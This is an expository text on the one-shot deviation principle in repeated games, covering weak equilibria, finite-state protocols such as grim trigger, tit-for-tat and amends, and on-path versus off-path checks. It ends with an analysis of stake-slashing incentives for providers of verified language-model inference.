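The proof uses lower semicontinuity only when a player departs from the protocol infinitely often. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger therefore also show, without assuming continuity, that if every player moves only finitely often along each course of play, a profile is subgame perfect exactly when it passes every one-shot check. Any deviation then has a last departure, and we can undo the departures by working backward from it.

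This covers every game with a last round, even if players choose from a continuum of actions. It also covers some games that go on forever, such as those in which each new generation of players acts once and then leaves. Suppose a different player decides at each stage of the infinite centipede, with the same payoffs as before. The profile in which players at odd stages continue and players at even stages stop is now subgame perfect. A player at an even stage w who continues gets 1/(w + 2) instead of 1/w, and no single player can keep the game going forever.

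In a repeated game with no last round, the same agents usually act in every round, so this result does not apply and the check must rely on a property of payoffs.

### Weak and very weak equilibria

When payoffs are not continuous, a profile that passes every one-shot check still satisfies a relaxed form of subgame perfect equilibrium. *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2015) defines two such forms. A profile is a *weak* subgame perfect equilibrium if no agent gains from a finite deviation after any history, and a *very weak* one if no agent gains from a one-shot deviation after any history.

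Checking one-shot deviations is equivalent to checking finite deviations, because undoing the departures in a profitable finite deviation uncovers a profitable one-shot deviation. That deviation may occur at a history the profile never reaches. Suppose an agent can take a payoff of 1 immediately or move on to a choice between 2 and 0. Its protocol is to take 1, and to choose 0 if it ever moves on. No one-shot deviation at the start is profitable, but moving on and then choosing 2 gains 1. The only profitable one-shot deviation is at the second choice, which the protocol never reaches.

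Full subgame perfection is stronger because it also rules out profitable infinite deviations. The infinite centipede has a weak subgame perfect equilibrium that is not subgame perfect, and some games have weak equilibria but no subgame perfect equilibrium in pure protocols at all. Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues (2016), in *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria*, describe a game of this kind. Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann, and each can either end the game or pass. The following payoffs match the rankings in their example:

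| Outcome | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ends the game | 1 | 0 |
| Bob ends the game | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever ends it | 0 | 2 |

Suppose Ann always passes and Bob always ends the game. Ann would lose 1 by ending it herself. If Bob passes once, Ann passes too, and he ends the game at his next turn and still gets 1. The profile is therefore a weak subgame perfect equilibrium. But Bob gets 2 if he always passes, so the profile is not subgame perfect.

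No other pure profile is subgame perfect either. If Ann planned never to end the game from some point on, Bob would pass forever, and she would do better to end it. So she must plan to end it at infinitely many of her turns. At Bob's turn just before any of these after her first turn, he must end the game, since passing would give him 0. Ann can therefore get 2 by passing until Bob ends the game, so she must pass at every earlier turn. But then she can plan to end it at only one turn, which contradicts her planning to end it at infinitely many.

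Weak and full subgame perfection agree when payoffs are lower semicontinuous. Brihaye and colleagues state this for upper-semicontinuous *costs*, which is the same condition with the sign reversed. Bruyère and colleagues state it for upper-semicontinuous payoffs, but this must be a slip, since the infinite centipede is a counterexample.

### Mean-payoff games

In a *mean-payoff game*, players move along the edges of a finite graph. Each move gives every player a reward, and a player's payoff is its long-run average reward. Since the average may not converge, Brice uses its limit inferior, roughly the lowest value it keeps returning to. The game in which Ann and Bob can end or pass is a mean-payoff game if each outcome in the table gives the players its listed amounts in every round from then on.

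Mean-payoff games may have no subgame perfect equilibrium, but they always have a weak one. Bruyère and colleagues proved this for all games on finite graphs in which payoffs do not depend on any finite opening part of play, and Brice gives a much shorter proof for mean-payoff games. Brice also proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has a weak subgame perfect equilibrium in which each player's payoff lies in a given interval. The corresponding problem for full subgame perfection in mean-payoff games is also NP-complete.

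Brice's method attaches to each position the minimum payoff that the player who moves there will accept. Initially there are no minimums. At each step, the new minimum is the best payoff the player can guarantee by choosing one move, assuming that play afterwards respects everyone's current minimums. Only one move has to be considered because the one-shot check is equivalent to the check for all finite deviations. In the game between Ann and Bob, the minimums change as follows:

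| Step | Ann's minimum at her turns | Bob's minimum at his turns | Outcomes from the start that respect both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | All |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Ann ends the game at her first turn, or Bob ends it at any turn |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Bob ends the game at any turn |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Bob ends the game at any turn |

At step 1, both players can secure 1 by ending the game. This excludes endless passing, which gives Ann 0, and any outcome in which Ann ends the game after Bob has had a turn, which gives Bob 0. Bob must therefore end the game eventually if Ann passes at her first turn, so passing now guarantees her 2. Later steps change nothing. Every weak subgame perfect equilibrium gives Ann 2 and Bob 1.

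A weak equilibrium may be enough if some outside mechanism deters endless deviations. Bruyère and colleagues suggest punishing each deviation with a small fixed probability. An agent that deviates once will probably escape punishment, but one that keeps deviating forever will be caught with probability one. They compare this to the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, which temporarily denies bandwidth to users who deviate.

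Agents can also create this deterrent themselves by randomising. Suppose Ann ends the game with probability 0.01 at each of her turns, and Bob always ends it at his. If Bob passes forever, Ann eventually ends the game and he gets 0 instead of 1. Bob now has no profitable deviation, finite or infinite. Ann could gain only 0.01 by never ending the game. Brice notes that known examples need only this mild kind of randomisation. It is an open question whether, for every ε > 0, every mean-payoff game has a randomised equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than ε after any history.

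### Profiles under which play always ends

One version of the principle appears to need no condition on payoffs. Abramsky and Winschel (2018), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, use coalgebra, a mathematical theory of infinite structures that unfold step by step. They prove a one-deviation principle for *strongly convergent* profiles, under which play ends after finitely many moves from every history. Their main application is the dollar auction, in which two bidders take turns raising their bids and the loser also pays. They prove that it has exactly two equilibria of this kind, and in each, one bidder always continues and the other always stops.

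This framework assigns payoffs only to finite courses of play, so the principle does not cover a deviation that makes play endless. The profile in the infinite centipede is strongly convergent, since play ends within two moves of any history. It satisfies Abramsky and Winschel's definition of subgame perfect equilibrium even though Bob would gain by never stopping. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically*, argue that the definition is closer to passing every one-shot check than to subgame perfection in the usual sense. They extend the framework to infinite courses of play and prove that passing every one-shot check is equivalent to subgame perfection if payoffs are continuous. In the dollar auction, endless bidding costs both players an unlimited amount, so payoffs do not jump upwards at infinity and neither bidder can gain by never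 stopping.

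## Checking a finite-state protocol state by state

Discounting rules out these failures, so the one-shot check is conclusive for discounted payoffs. But the check must cover every history, and a game with no last round has infinitely many. It becomes a finite calculation when a protocol groups histories into finitely many states. Under the Grim Strategy, Ann's next action depends only on whether anybody has ever withheld, so one check covers all the histories in which somebody has, and another covers the rest.

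### Protocols as machines

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) describes finite-state protocols as *Moore machines*. A machine has a finite set of states, an initial state, an output function that assigns an action to each state, and a transition function that determines the next state. In Rubinstein's model, each agent has its own machine, whose next state depends on its current state and the other agent's action. *Tit-for-tat*, which helps in round 0 and then copies the other agent's last action, needs two states, one for helping and one for withholding.

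A one-shot check is easier when the whole profile is described as a single joint machine. In each state w, the profile prescribes a combination of actions f(w), one for each agent. If the agents take the combination a, whether or not the profile prescribes it, the next state is τ(w, a). Two machines with two states each make a joint machine with up to four states, one for each pair of states.

Some protocols cannot be represented by a finite-state machine. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) mentions a player who cooperates for one round, defects for two, cooperates for four, and so on. An agent following this rule has to count ever longer blocks of rounds, so no finite number of states is enough. A protocol that depends only on the last k rounds does have a finite machine. In the donation game there are 4ᵏ possible records of k rounds, so the machine needs at most 4 states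 for k = 1 and 64 for k = 3, plus any needed for the opening rounds.

### Equations and inequalities

The profile prescribes the same actions after any two histories that lead to the same state, and any given combination of actions then leads to the same next state. Continuation payoffs and one-shot gains are therefore the same after both histories, so one check per state covers every history that leads to it.

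Write Vᵢ(w) for agent i's continuation payoff in state w. It satisfies the same equation as before, with states in place of histories:

Vᵢ(w) = (1 − δ)uᵢ(f(w)) + δVᵢ(τ(w, f(w))).

This gives each agent one linear equation per state, and because δ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. If nothing is random, we can find the solution by following the prescribed transitions until they repeat.

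By the one-shot theorem, the profile is subgame perfect if and only if

Vᵢ(w) ≥ (1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δVᵢ(τ(w, a))

for every state w, every agent i and every alternative action aᵢ, where a combines aᵢ with the actions prescribed for the others. Expected values again replace the payoffs if agents randomise, and also if transitions depend on a noisy public signal of what they did.

With n agents who have m actions each, a machine with S states requires checking S × n × (m − 1) inequalities. Twenty states, ten agents and four actions give 600. The number can grow quickly if each agent has its own machine. Ten agents with two-state machines can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, which would require 30,720 inequalities. We can skip a state only if no history leads to it. States that arise only after several agents break the rules at once still need checking, because subgame perfection covers those histories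 too.

### Permanent punishment

The Grim Strategy, also known as *grim trigger*, has two joint states: "help", which lasts as long as both agents help, and "punish", which never ends. The continuation payoffs are 2 in the help state and 0 in the punish state. Ann's two inequalities are:

- Help state: 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ × 0, which holds if δ ≥ 1/3.
- Punish state: 0 ≥ −(1 − δ) + δ × 0, which always holds.

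Bob's checks are identical, so the profile is subgame perfect exactly when δ ≥ 1/3. For general benefits and costs, the threshold is c/b. It is 1/2 in the lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and in Xu (2025), *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 7*, because they use the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 1 in every outcome. The added constant doesn't change how the payoffs compare.

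The result depends on how the machine responds to an agent's own withholding. Rubinstein's version of the strategy switches to withholding only when the *other* agent withholds. If Ann withholds once, Bob's machine switches but hers does not, so in the next round she is supposed to help while he withholds. Helping lowers her payoff by 1 in that round and brings no later benefit, because Bob will withhold forever whatever she does. She gains 1 − δ by withholding instead, so the profile fails at every discount factor. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies this flaw and corrects it by moving both agents to the punish state when either withholds.

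### Punishment for a limited time

Permanent punishment is costly if somebody withholds by accident. Suppose instead that after any withholding, both agents withhold for T rounds and then return to helping, whatever either does in the meantime. The machine has one help state and T punishment states. At the start of the punishment, the continuation payoff is 2δᵀ, because both agents get 0 for T rounds and 2 per round afterwards. The inequality in the help state is

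2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ × 2δᵀ.

Dividing by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

1 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

The left side is what Ann gains by withholding now, and the right side is the discounted value of the T rounds of mutual help that she loses. During the punishment, an agent who helps loses 1 and changes nothing else, so the inequalities in the punishment states always hold.

| Rounds of punishment | Lowest δ at which the profile is subgame perfect |
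|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.334 |
| Permanent | 0.333 |

Most of the benefit of permanent punishment comes from the first two or three rounds. By the same steps as Xu uses, the number of punishment rounds T must be at least log((3δ − 1)/2)/log δ − 1 for a given δ. At δ = 0.4 this is 1.51, so two rounds are enough. At δ = 0.34 it is 3.27, so agents need four.

In Xu's version, an agent who helps during the punishment restarts it, which further deters agents from leaving the punishment early. This deterrent is weakest in the first round, when restarting delays the return to mutual help by only one round. If no agent wants to leave in that round, none wants to leave later.

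### Tit-for-tat

When both agents use tit-for-tat, the joint state consists of the action that each is about to copy. Suppose Ann is due to help and Bob to withhold. If both comply, they swap roles every round. Ann's payoffs are −1, 3, −1, 3, …, worth (3δ − 1)/(1 + δ). If she is due to withhold instead, the sequence starts with 3 and is worth (3 − δ)/(1 + δ).

| Prescribed actions (Ann, Bob) | Ann's payoff if she complies | Ann's payoff if she departs once | Condition for no gain |
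|---|---|---|---|
| Help, help | 2 | (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Help, withhold | (3δ − 1)/(1 + δ) | 0 | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Withhold, help | (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) | 2 | δ ≤ 1/3 |
| Withhold, withhold | 0 | (3δ − 1)/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 1/3 |

All four conditions hold only at δ = 1/3. At δ = 0.9, for example, Ann gains about 0.89 by forgiving Bob after he withholds once, because if she retaliated, the two would take turns withholding forever.

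In each row, the payoff from helping minus the payoff from withholding is (3δ − 1)/(1 + δ). If Ann helps instead of withholding, she loses 1 now and gains 3 in the next round, when Bob copies her help. She then copies his help, he copies hers, and so on. The total effect on her payoff is (1 − δ)(−1 + 3δ − δ² + 3δ³ − …), whatever the current state. Helping is therefore better than withholding in all four states if δ is above 1/3, and worse in all four if δ is below 1/3. Since tit-for-tat prescribes helping in two states and withholding in the other two, it can be optimal in all of them only if Ann is indifferent, which requires δ = 1/3.

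Tit-for-tat is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium for every δ ≥ 1/3. Suppose Bob uses it, and let hₜ be 1 if Ann helps in round t and 0 if she withholds. Bob helps in round 0 regardless, which is worth 3(1 − δ) to her. Each time she helps, she pays 1 and receives 3 one round later. Her total payoff is

3(1 − δ) + (1 − δ)(3δ − 1)(h₀ + δh₁ + δ²h₂ + …).

If δ ≥ 1/3, a player whose partner uses tit-for-tat can do no better than help in every round, which is what she does if she also uses tit-for-tat. The states where tit-for-tat fails the one-shot deviation check arise only after somebody has withheld help, so they do not affect the Nash condition.

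Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain the problem with a principle they call *subgame parity*. If Bob's protocol continues in the same way after two different histories, then in a subgame perfect equilibrium Ann must get the same payoff after both, because her continuation protocols, even if they differ, must both be best replies to the same behaviour. Under tit-for-tat, Bob's future behaviour depends only on Ann's last action, so the first and third rows of the table must give her equal payoffs, as must the second and fourth. Each requirement gives δ = 1/3.

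In other prisoner's dilemmas the two requirements can conflict. In an exercise by Ali, mutual effort gives each agent 3, mutual shirking gives each 1, and an agent who shirks while the other works gets 4 and leaves the other with −1. Tit-for-tat passes the check in one pair of states only if δ = 1/4 and in the other pair only if δ = 2/3, so it is never subgame perfect.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a general result about *reactive* protocols, which depend only on the other agent's past actions. Suppose Bob's protocol is reactive, Ann's is arbitrary, and neither randomises. If the profile is subgame perfect for a whole range of values of Ann's discount factor δ, however narrow, then both agents always withhold. To see why, compare two histories in which Ann's actions are the same but Bob's differ. Bob's protocol continues identically after both, so by parity Ann's payoffs are equal at every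 δ in the range. Two discounted sums can be equal across a whole range of δ only if the payoffs are equal in every round. Each outcome of the stage game gives Ann a different payoff, so play must be the same after both histories. Bob's past actions therefore never affect later play, and he has no reason to help. Since Bob always withholds, Ann does too.

A cooperative protocol that works for a range of discount factors must therefore depend on an agent's own past actions, as the corrected Grim Strategy does.

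### Accepting punishment

The same repair works for tit-for-tat. FAO describes a variant by Sugden, called T1, that tracks whether each agent is in good standing. An agent loses its good standing by withholding when it should have helped, and regains it by helping once. Each agent helps if the other is in good standing or if it has lost its own, and otherwise withholds. If Ann withholds by mistake, she helps in the next round while Bob withholds, and then both help again.

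T1 needs only three joint states: both agents help, Ann makes amends, or Bob makes amends. If both lose their standing at once, both help in the next round, just as they would if both were in good standing, so these two cases can share a state. Ann's inequalities are:

- Both help: 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ(3δ − 1), which holds if δ ≥ 1/3.
- Ann makes amends: 3δ − 1 ≥ δ(3δ − 1), which holds if δ ≥ 1/3.
- Bob makes amends: 3 − δ ≥ 2, which always holds.

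T1 is therefore subgame perfect whenever δ ≥ 1/3. It works at the same discount factors as permanent punishment, although its punishment lasts only one round. Mutual withholding reduces an offender's payoff for that round from 2 to 0, whereas amends reduce it to −1.

Sugden also considers longer reparations, and argues that they must be heavy enough to deter deliberate offences but light enough that an offender will accept them. Suppose an agent that withholds while the other helps must then help for r rounds while the other withholds. Deterrence requires 3(δ + δ² + … + δʳ) ≥ 1, which becomes easier to satisfy as r grows. Acceptance requires the offender's payoff from complying at the start of the reparation, 3δʳ − 1, to be at least 0, because the offender could get 0 by never helping again. This condition becomes harder to satisfy as r grows. For r = 2, deterrence requires only δ ≥ 0.264,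 but acceptance requires δ ≥ 0.577. A permanent reparation, with infinite r, fails the acceptance condition at every δ.

*The logic of contrition* studies a strategy of this type, Contrite Tit For Tat, and finds that it recovers well from mistakes in carrying out actions. But it is vulnerable to mistakes of perception, because agents that disagree about who withheld may also disagree about who owes amends.

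### Finding and relaxing the binding state

A state *binds* if its inequality is the first to fail as δ falls. The table compares the protocols that are subgame perfect for a range of discount factors. Its last column gives continuation payoffs at δ = 0.9, just after one agent has withheld by mistake.

| Protocol | Joint states | Lowest δ | Binding state | Payoffs after a mistake (offender, other) |
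|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment | 2 | 0.333 | Both help | 0, 0 |
| One round of mutual punishment | 2 | 0.5 | Both help | 1.8, 1.8 |
| Two rounds of mutual punishment | 3 | 0.366 | Both help | 1.62, 1.62 |
| One round of amends | 3 | 0.333 | Both help, and offender makes amends | 1.7, 2.1 |
| Two rounds of amends | 5 | 0.577 | Offender starts to make amends | 1.43, 2.19 |

If the constraint binds in the help state, the punishment is too mild, and a designer can make it longer or harsher for the offender. If the constraint binds in a punishment state, the designer should make the punishment lighter or shorter. With two rounds of amends, for instance, a harsher penalty would only raise the threshold.

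No change to the punishment can bring the threshold for permanent mutual help below 1/3. An agent can always secure 0 by withholding, so an agent that withholds once gets at least 3(1 − δ), which exceeds 2 if δ is below 1/3. To lower the threshold further, the designer has to change the game itself, for example by halving the cost of helping, which reduces the threshold to 1/6. If discounting reflects the passage of time, the designer can also raise δ by shortening the rounds. Halving the length of each round raises a δ of 0.25 to 0.5.

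Limited memory can also prevent a designer from lengthening a punishment. In one protocol, which Breitmoser discusses under the name "perfect tit-for-tat", both agents help if their actions matched in the last round and withhold otherwise. It punishes for one round and needs δ ≥ 1/2. A protocol that depends only on the last round cannot punish with exactly two rounds of mutual withholding, because both rounds leave the same record.

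Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, get around this limit by giving players a third action, opting out of a round for a small fixed payoff. In their game, each of n players can contribute 1 to a pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among the participants. There is no discounting, and the equilibria are Nash equilibria among protocols that depend only on the last round. The group version of perfect tit-for-tat, called all-or-none, is an equilibrium if r ≥ 2n/(n + 1). The paper's best protocols respond to a defection with one round of defecting and one of opting out, which leave different records. This reduces the lowest possible threshold for r to 3n/(2n + 1).

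With three players, the threshold for r falls from 1.5 to about 1.29. At r = 1.4, a player who keeps its contribution gains 1 − 1.4/3, or about 0.53. A round of full cooperation is worth 0.4, so losing one such round is not enough to deter this. Losing two is enough, provided that the payoff from opting out is at most 0.27, since a higher payoff would make the punishment too weak.

These calculations assume that agents don't care how many states their machines have. Rubinstein considers agents who care first about their long-run average payoff but, when two machines earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states. If both agents use the Grim Strategy, they never enter the punishment state, so either agent can delete it without losing payoff. Neither the Grim Strategy nor tit-for-tat is then a Nash equilibrium. Rubinstein also shows that permanent mutual help cannot be sustained if this preference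 applies at every stage of play.

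## Histories the profile allows and histories it rules out

A state-by-state check includes states that agents never enter while they all comply, such as the punish state of the Grim Strategy. These states matter even for a Nash equilibrium, which compares payoffs only from the start of play. A deviating agent passes through some of them, and what it can earn there affects whether deviating is worthwhile. But a profile can fail the check in some of these states and still be a Nash equilibrium, as tit-for-tat does for every δ ≥ 1/3.

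For each agent i, three sets of histories matter, and each contains the one before it:

- *On-path histories* have positive probability when everyone follows the profile.
- *Lone-deviator histories* have positive probability when the others follow the profile and agent i uses some protocol, which may be its own.
- *All histories* also include those in which several agents have departed.

The sets can differ greatly in size. In the donation game with a pure profile, the start of round 5 has one on-path history, 32 lone-deviator histories for Ann, and 1,024 histories in total. Ann has 2⁵ = 32 because she has two choices in each round while Bob's protocol fixes his. With ten agents, each agent still has 32 lone-deviator histories, but the total rises to about 10¹⁵. The sets coincide if every protocol gives every action positive probability, because every history is then on-path.

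### The on-path check

Every Nash equilibrium passes the one-shot check at on-path histories. Suppose agent i has a one-shot gain of g > 0 at an on-path history h in round t. If i deviates there and complies everywhere else, its payoff from the start of play rises by δᵗg times the probability of h, because play changes only when h occurs. This increase is positive, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium.

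*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) uses this kind of deviation to limit what agents can sustain when they see only a public signal of past play. The signal satisfies (ε, γ)-differential privacy, which means roughly that no single agent's action changes the signal's distribution by much. If an agent takes its best stage-game action at one on-path history and complies elsewhere, the signal barely changes, and so later payoffs barely change. In a Nash equilibrium, the immediate stage-game gain from this deviation must therefore be small, and the theorem bounds it by δ(ε + γ)/(1 − δ). For Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect, this bound applies only at on-path histories.

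A profile can pass the on-path check without being a Nash equilibrium. Ali states the opposite as a conjecture and sets an exercise that refutes it. In the exercise, tit-for-tat passes the check when δ ≥ 1/4, but an agent gains by shirking forever when δ < 1/3.

The penance profile, in which an offender must help forever while the other agent never helps again, has the same thresholds in the donation game. If Ann withholds once and then returns to the protocol, she has to do the penance, and her payoff is 3(1 − δ) − δ = 3 − 4δ. This is at most 2 when δ ≥ 1/4, so the on-path check passes. But if she never helps at all, she gets 3(1 − δ), which exceeds 2 when δ < 1/3. At δ = 0.3, her options are:

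| Ann's plan | Her payoffs by round | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2 |
| Withhold once, then do the penance | 3, −1, −1, −1, … | 1.8 |
| Withhold twice, then do the penance | 3, 0, −1, −1, … | 2.01 |
| Withhold three times, then do the penance | 3, 0, 0, −1, … | 2.073 |
| Withhold forever | 3, 0, 0, 0, … | 2.1 |

Here two departures are enough to be profitable together, whereas the failures under long-run averages need an endless deviation. The first departure has a one-shot gain of −0.2. The second, skipping a round of penance, gains 0.7 when it happens, so the total is −0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.01. The on-path check counts only the first gain, because the second arises at a history that only Ann's own offence can produce. In Brice's terms, the profile is a *very weak* Nash equilibrium, which withstands one-shot deviations judged from the start of play, but not a *weak* one,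 which would withstand all finite deviations.

The check is too lenient here because it counts a punishment that Ann has to inflict on herself. Bob can hold her payoff to 0 by never helping, but it falls to −1 only if she helps.

More familiar protocols can have the same defect. Suppose that helping an agent who withholds yields 1 instead of −1, and the other payoffs stay the same. This is a version of the game of chicken, in which mutual withholding is the worst outcome for both agents. The Grim Strategy passes the on-path check for δ ≥ 1/3, as before. But after withholding once, an agent does better to help during the punishment, for a total of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium only if δ ≥ 1/2. Even then it is not subgame perfect, because after a deviation the profile requires both agents to withhold forever, though each would do better by helping. *An Approximate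 Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) also gives a game in which two grim trigger strategies are in equilibrium after the histories they produce, but not after a defection.

### Histories that one agent can reach alone

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent has a profitable one-shot deviation at any of its own lone-deviator histories. If agent i follows an alternative protocol while the others comply, every history that arises is a lone-deviator history for i. Under this condition, none of the one-shot gains at these histories is positive, so by the telescoping identity the total gain from the alternative cannot be positive either.

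These are also the histories in the single-agent decision problem that Ray uses to prove the one-shot theorem. The check therefore shows that each agent's protocol is optimal in every situation the agent could have reached by its own actions alone, which is more than a Nash equilibrium requires.

A profile can fail this check and still be a Nash equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, Ann gains 0.1 whenever she skips a round of penance. But her initial offence has a one-shot gain of −2.6, and skipping the penance forever recovers only 0.9. She loses 1.7 overall, so she has no reason to offend. A Nash equilibrium allows profitable departures at later histories if the agent loses enough by reaching those histories. To decide exactly whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium, we have to compute the best payoff each agent can get against the others' protocols and compare it with the payoff from complying.

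A designer can still require the lone-deviator check without losing any Nash equilibrium outcome, at least when agents discount payoffs and have finitely many actions. Starting from any Nash equilibrium, the designer changes only what each agent does after its own departures, replacing it with a best reply to the others from that point. This leaves play on the path and the other agents' incentives unchanged, because any history that Ann and Bob can each reach alone must be on-path. The new profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, and it passes the check. In the penance profile, the change makes offenders withhold, which gives the outcome of the Grim Strategy after a single offence.

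This repair does not make the other agents willing to punish. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) builds Nash equilibria with a function that labels each history with the first player to deviate from the intended play, if any, so the other players know whom to punish. Their payoffs from punishing do not matter for a Nash equilibrium, since none of them can make another player deviate.

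### All histories

Brice gives an example of a threat that the lone-deviator check cannot detect. One player can stay or pass the move to a second player, who can also stay or go to a position where both get 1. In every other outcome, both get 0. Suppose both plan to stay. The first player gains nothing by passing the move, and the second gets no move unless the first departs from the plan, so the profile passes the check. But if the second player did get the move, he would gain 1 by abandoning his plan.

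The donation game has similar profiles. Suppose that after one agent withholds while the other helps, both withhold until the victim helps again, and then they return to mutual help. Under the protocol, the victim never does this. If Ann offends, she cannot end the punishment herself, so she has no profitable deviation at her lone-deviator histories when δ ≥ 1/3. The same is true for Bob, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. But at δ = 0.9, if Ann has offended, Bob gets 0 by following the protocol and −0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7 by helping once. Ann could therefore expect him to end the punishment.

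Checking every agent at all histories rules out such threats, and under discounting it is equivalent to checking subgame perfection. A profile that passes at all histories also passes the lone-deviator check in the continuation game after each history, so it is a Nash equilibrium of every continuation game. Conversely, if a profile is a Nash equilibrium of every continuation game, no agent has a profitable one-shot deviation at any history, because each history is on-path in the continuation game that starts there.

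| Profile | δ | On-path histories | Lone-deviator histories | All histories | Nash equilibrium | Subgame perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penance | 0.3 | Pass | Fail | Fail | No | No |
| Penance | 0.9 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes | No |
| Victim can forgive but never does | 0.9 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes | No |
| Grim Strategy | 0.9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes | Yes |

The penance profile gets the same three results at both discount factors, but it is a Nash equilibrium at only one of them. Determining whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium therefore sometimes requires the sizes of the one-shot gains as well as their signs.

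Game theorists have also studied requirements between Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection. Kalai and Neme (1992), in *The Strength of a Little Perfection*, introduce a measure of partial subgame perfection and show that equilibria in reactive strategies such as tit-for-tat do not satisfy even a partial version. When agents see only part of past play, an off-path check also depends on what they believe has happened. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) avoids this dependence by requiring that no one-shot deviation be profitable at any history in an information set the profile never reaches.

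### A deposit that shrinks

The difference between on-path and off-path checks matters in practice for protocols that secure good behaviour with deposits. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen model a provider that answers queries with a language model. The provider deposits a stake S and earns a reward r per round. It can cheat by running a cheaper model than it promised, saving Δ. With probability c, a verifier reruns the query and detects any cheating. The protocol then *slashes* the stake, confiscating a fraction α of what is left. An initial stake S₀ therefore shrinks to S₀(1 − α)ᵏ after k detections.

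Cheating once saves Δ and costs cαS on average. Designers of such systems therefore often rely on a one-round test, cαS ≥ Δ. With c = 0.01, α = 0.2 and Δ = 0.25r, the stake S must be at least 125r.

In this model audits are perfect, so an honest provider never loses any stake. The stake is S₀ at every on-path history, and the one-round test at S₀ is exactly the on-path check. It takes no account of what cheating does to later penalties. Each detection makes the next one cheaper for the provider, while the saving from cheating stays the same. If the provider cheats in every round, its expected stake in round t is S₀(1 − cα)ᵗ, and its total gain over honesty, without the factor 1 − δ, is

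Δ/(1 − δ) − cαS₀/(1 − δ + δcα).

This is positive unless

cαS₀ ≥ Δ(1 + δcα/(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.95, the factor in brackets is 1.038, which raises the required stake from 125r to about 130r. At δ = 0.99, the required stake is about 150r, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

Shang and colleagues derive this condition as necessary for subgame perfection, and it is also necessary and sufficient for honesty to be a Nash equilibrium. If cheating is worthwhile at some stake, waiting only delays the gain. Cheating is even more worthwhile at a lower stake, so a provider that has started has no reason to stop. The best deviation is therefore to cheat in every round, and the condition makes that unprofitable.

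Subgame perfection also requires honesty to be optimal after the provider has cheated and lost part of its stake. If it cheats once at stake S and then returns to honesty, it earns r in every later round, whatever stake remains. Its one-shot gain is therefore Δ − cαS at the *current* stake. The table starts from S₀ = 130r, just above the Nash requirement at δ = 0.95, and gives gains as multiples of r without the factor 1 − δ:

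| Detections so far | Stake | Gain from cheating once | Gain from cheating forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 104 | 0.042 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 83.2 | 0.084 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 42.6 | 0.165 | 3.36 |

Cheating becomes profitable after a single detection. A larger initial stake only delays this, because repeated slashing eventually brings any stake below Δ/(cα). If the provider can keep working with whatever stake remains, permanent honesty is not subgame perfect for any S₀, any δ or any α below 1.

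Shang and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that, by the one-shot deviation principle, "it suffices to analyze public behavioral deviations on the equilibrium path". If they mean one-shot deviations at on-path histories, the one-round test would be sufficient, but their own analysis of permanent cheating shows that it isn't. If they mean longer deviations that begin on the path, ruling them out establishes only a Nash equilibrium. Their formal statement of the principle correctly includes every public history, but their approximate version of security compares payoffs only from the start of play, so it is an approximate form of Nash equilibrium.

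Which histories the profile rules out also depends on the assumption that audits are perfect. According to the paper, repeated runs of a language model can disagree because hardware and floating-point arithmetic differ. If an honest provider sometimes fails an audit, every number of slashes has positive probability under honest play. Histories with a very low stake are then on-path, and cheating is profitable there, so permanent honesty is not even a Nash equilibrium. The gain from cheating, measured at the start of play, may still be tiny if many false detections are unlikely.

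### How large the gain is

For δ = 0.95, Shang and colleagues report that permanent cheating would raise a provider's payoff by 5.4–8.2% under EigenAI, 2.6–3.9% under VeriLLM and 1.5–2.5% under Sertn AVS, three systems for verifying the output of language models. These figures assume that the stake only just passes the one-round test. The gain as a share of the honest payoff is then

(Δ/r) × δcα/(1 − δ + δcα).

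With c = 0.01, α = 0.2 and Δ = 0.25r, this is only 0.9% at δ = 0.95. Even the highest values in the paper's ranges for deployed systems give no more than 1.8%. A discount factor near 0.995, which gives 7.1% with the same parameters, fits the reported figures better. The paper's estimate that 0.5–1.5% of providers leave each day also implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995, higher than the 0.92 to 0.98 it uses.

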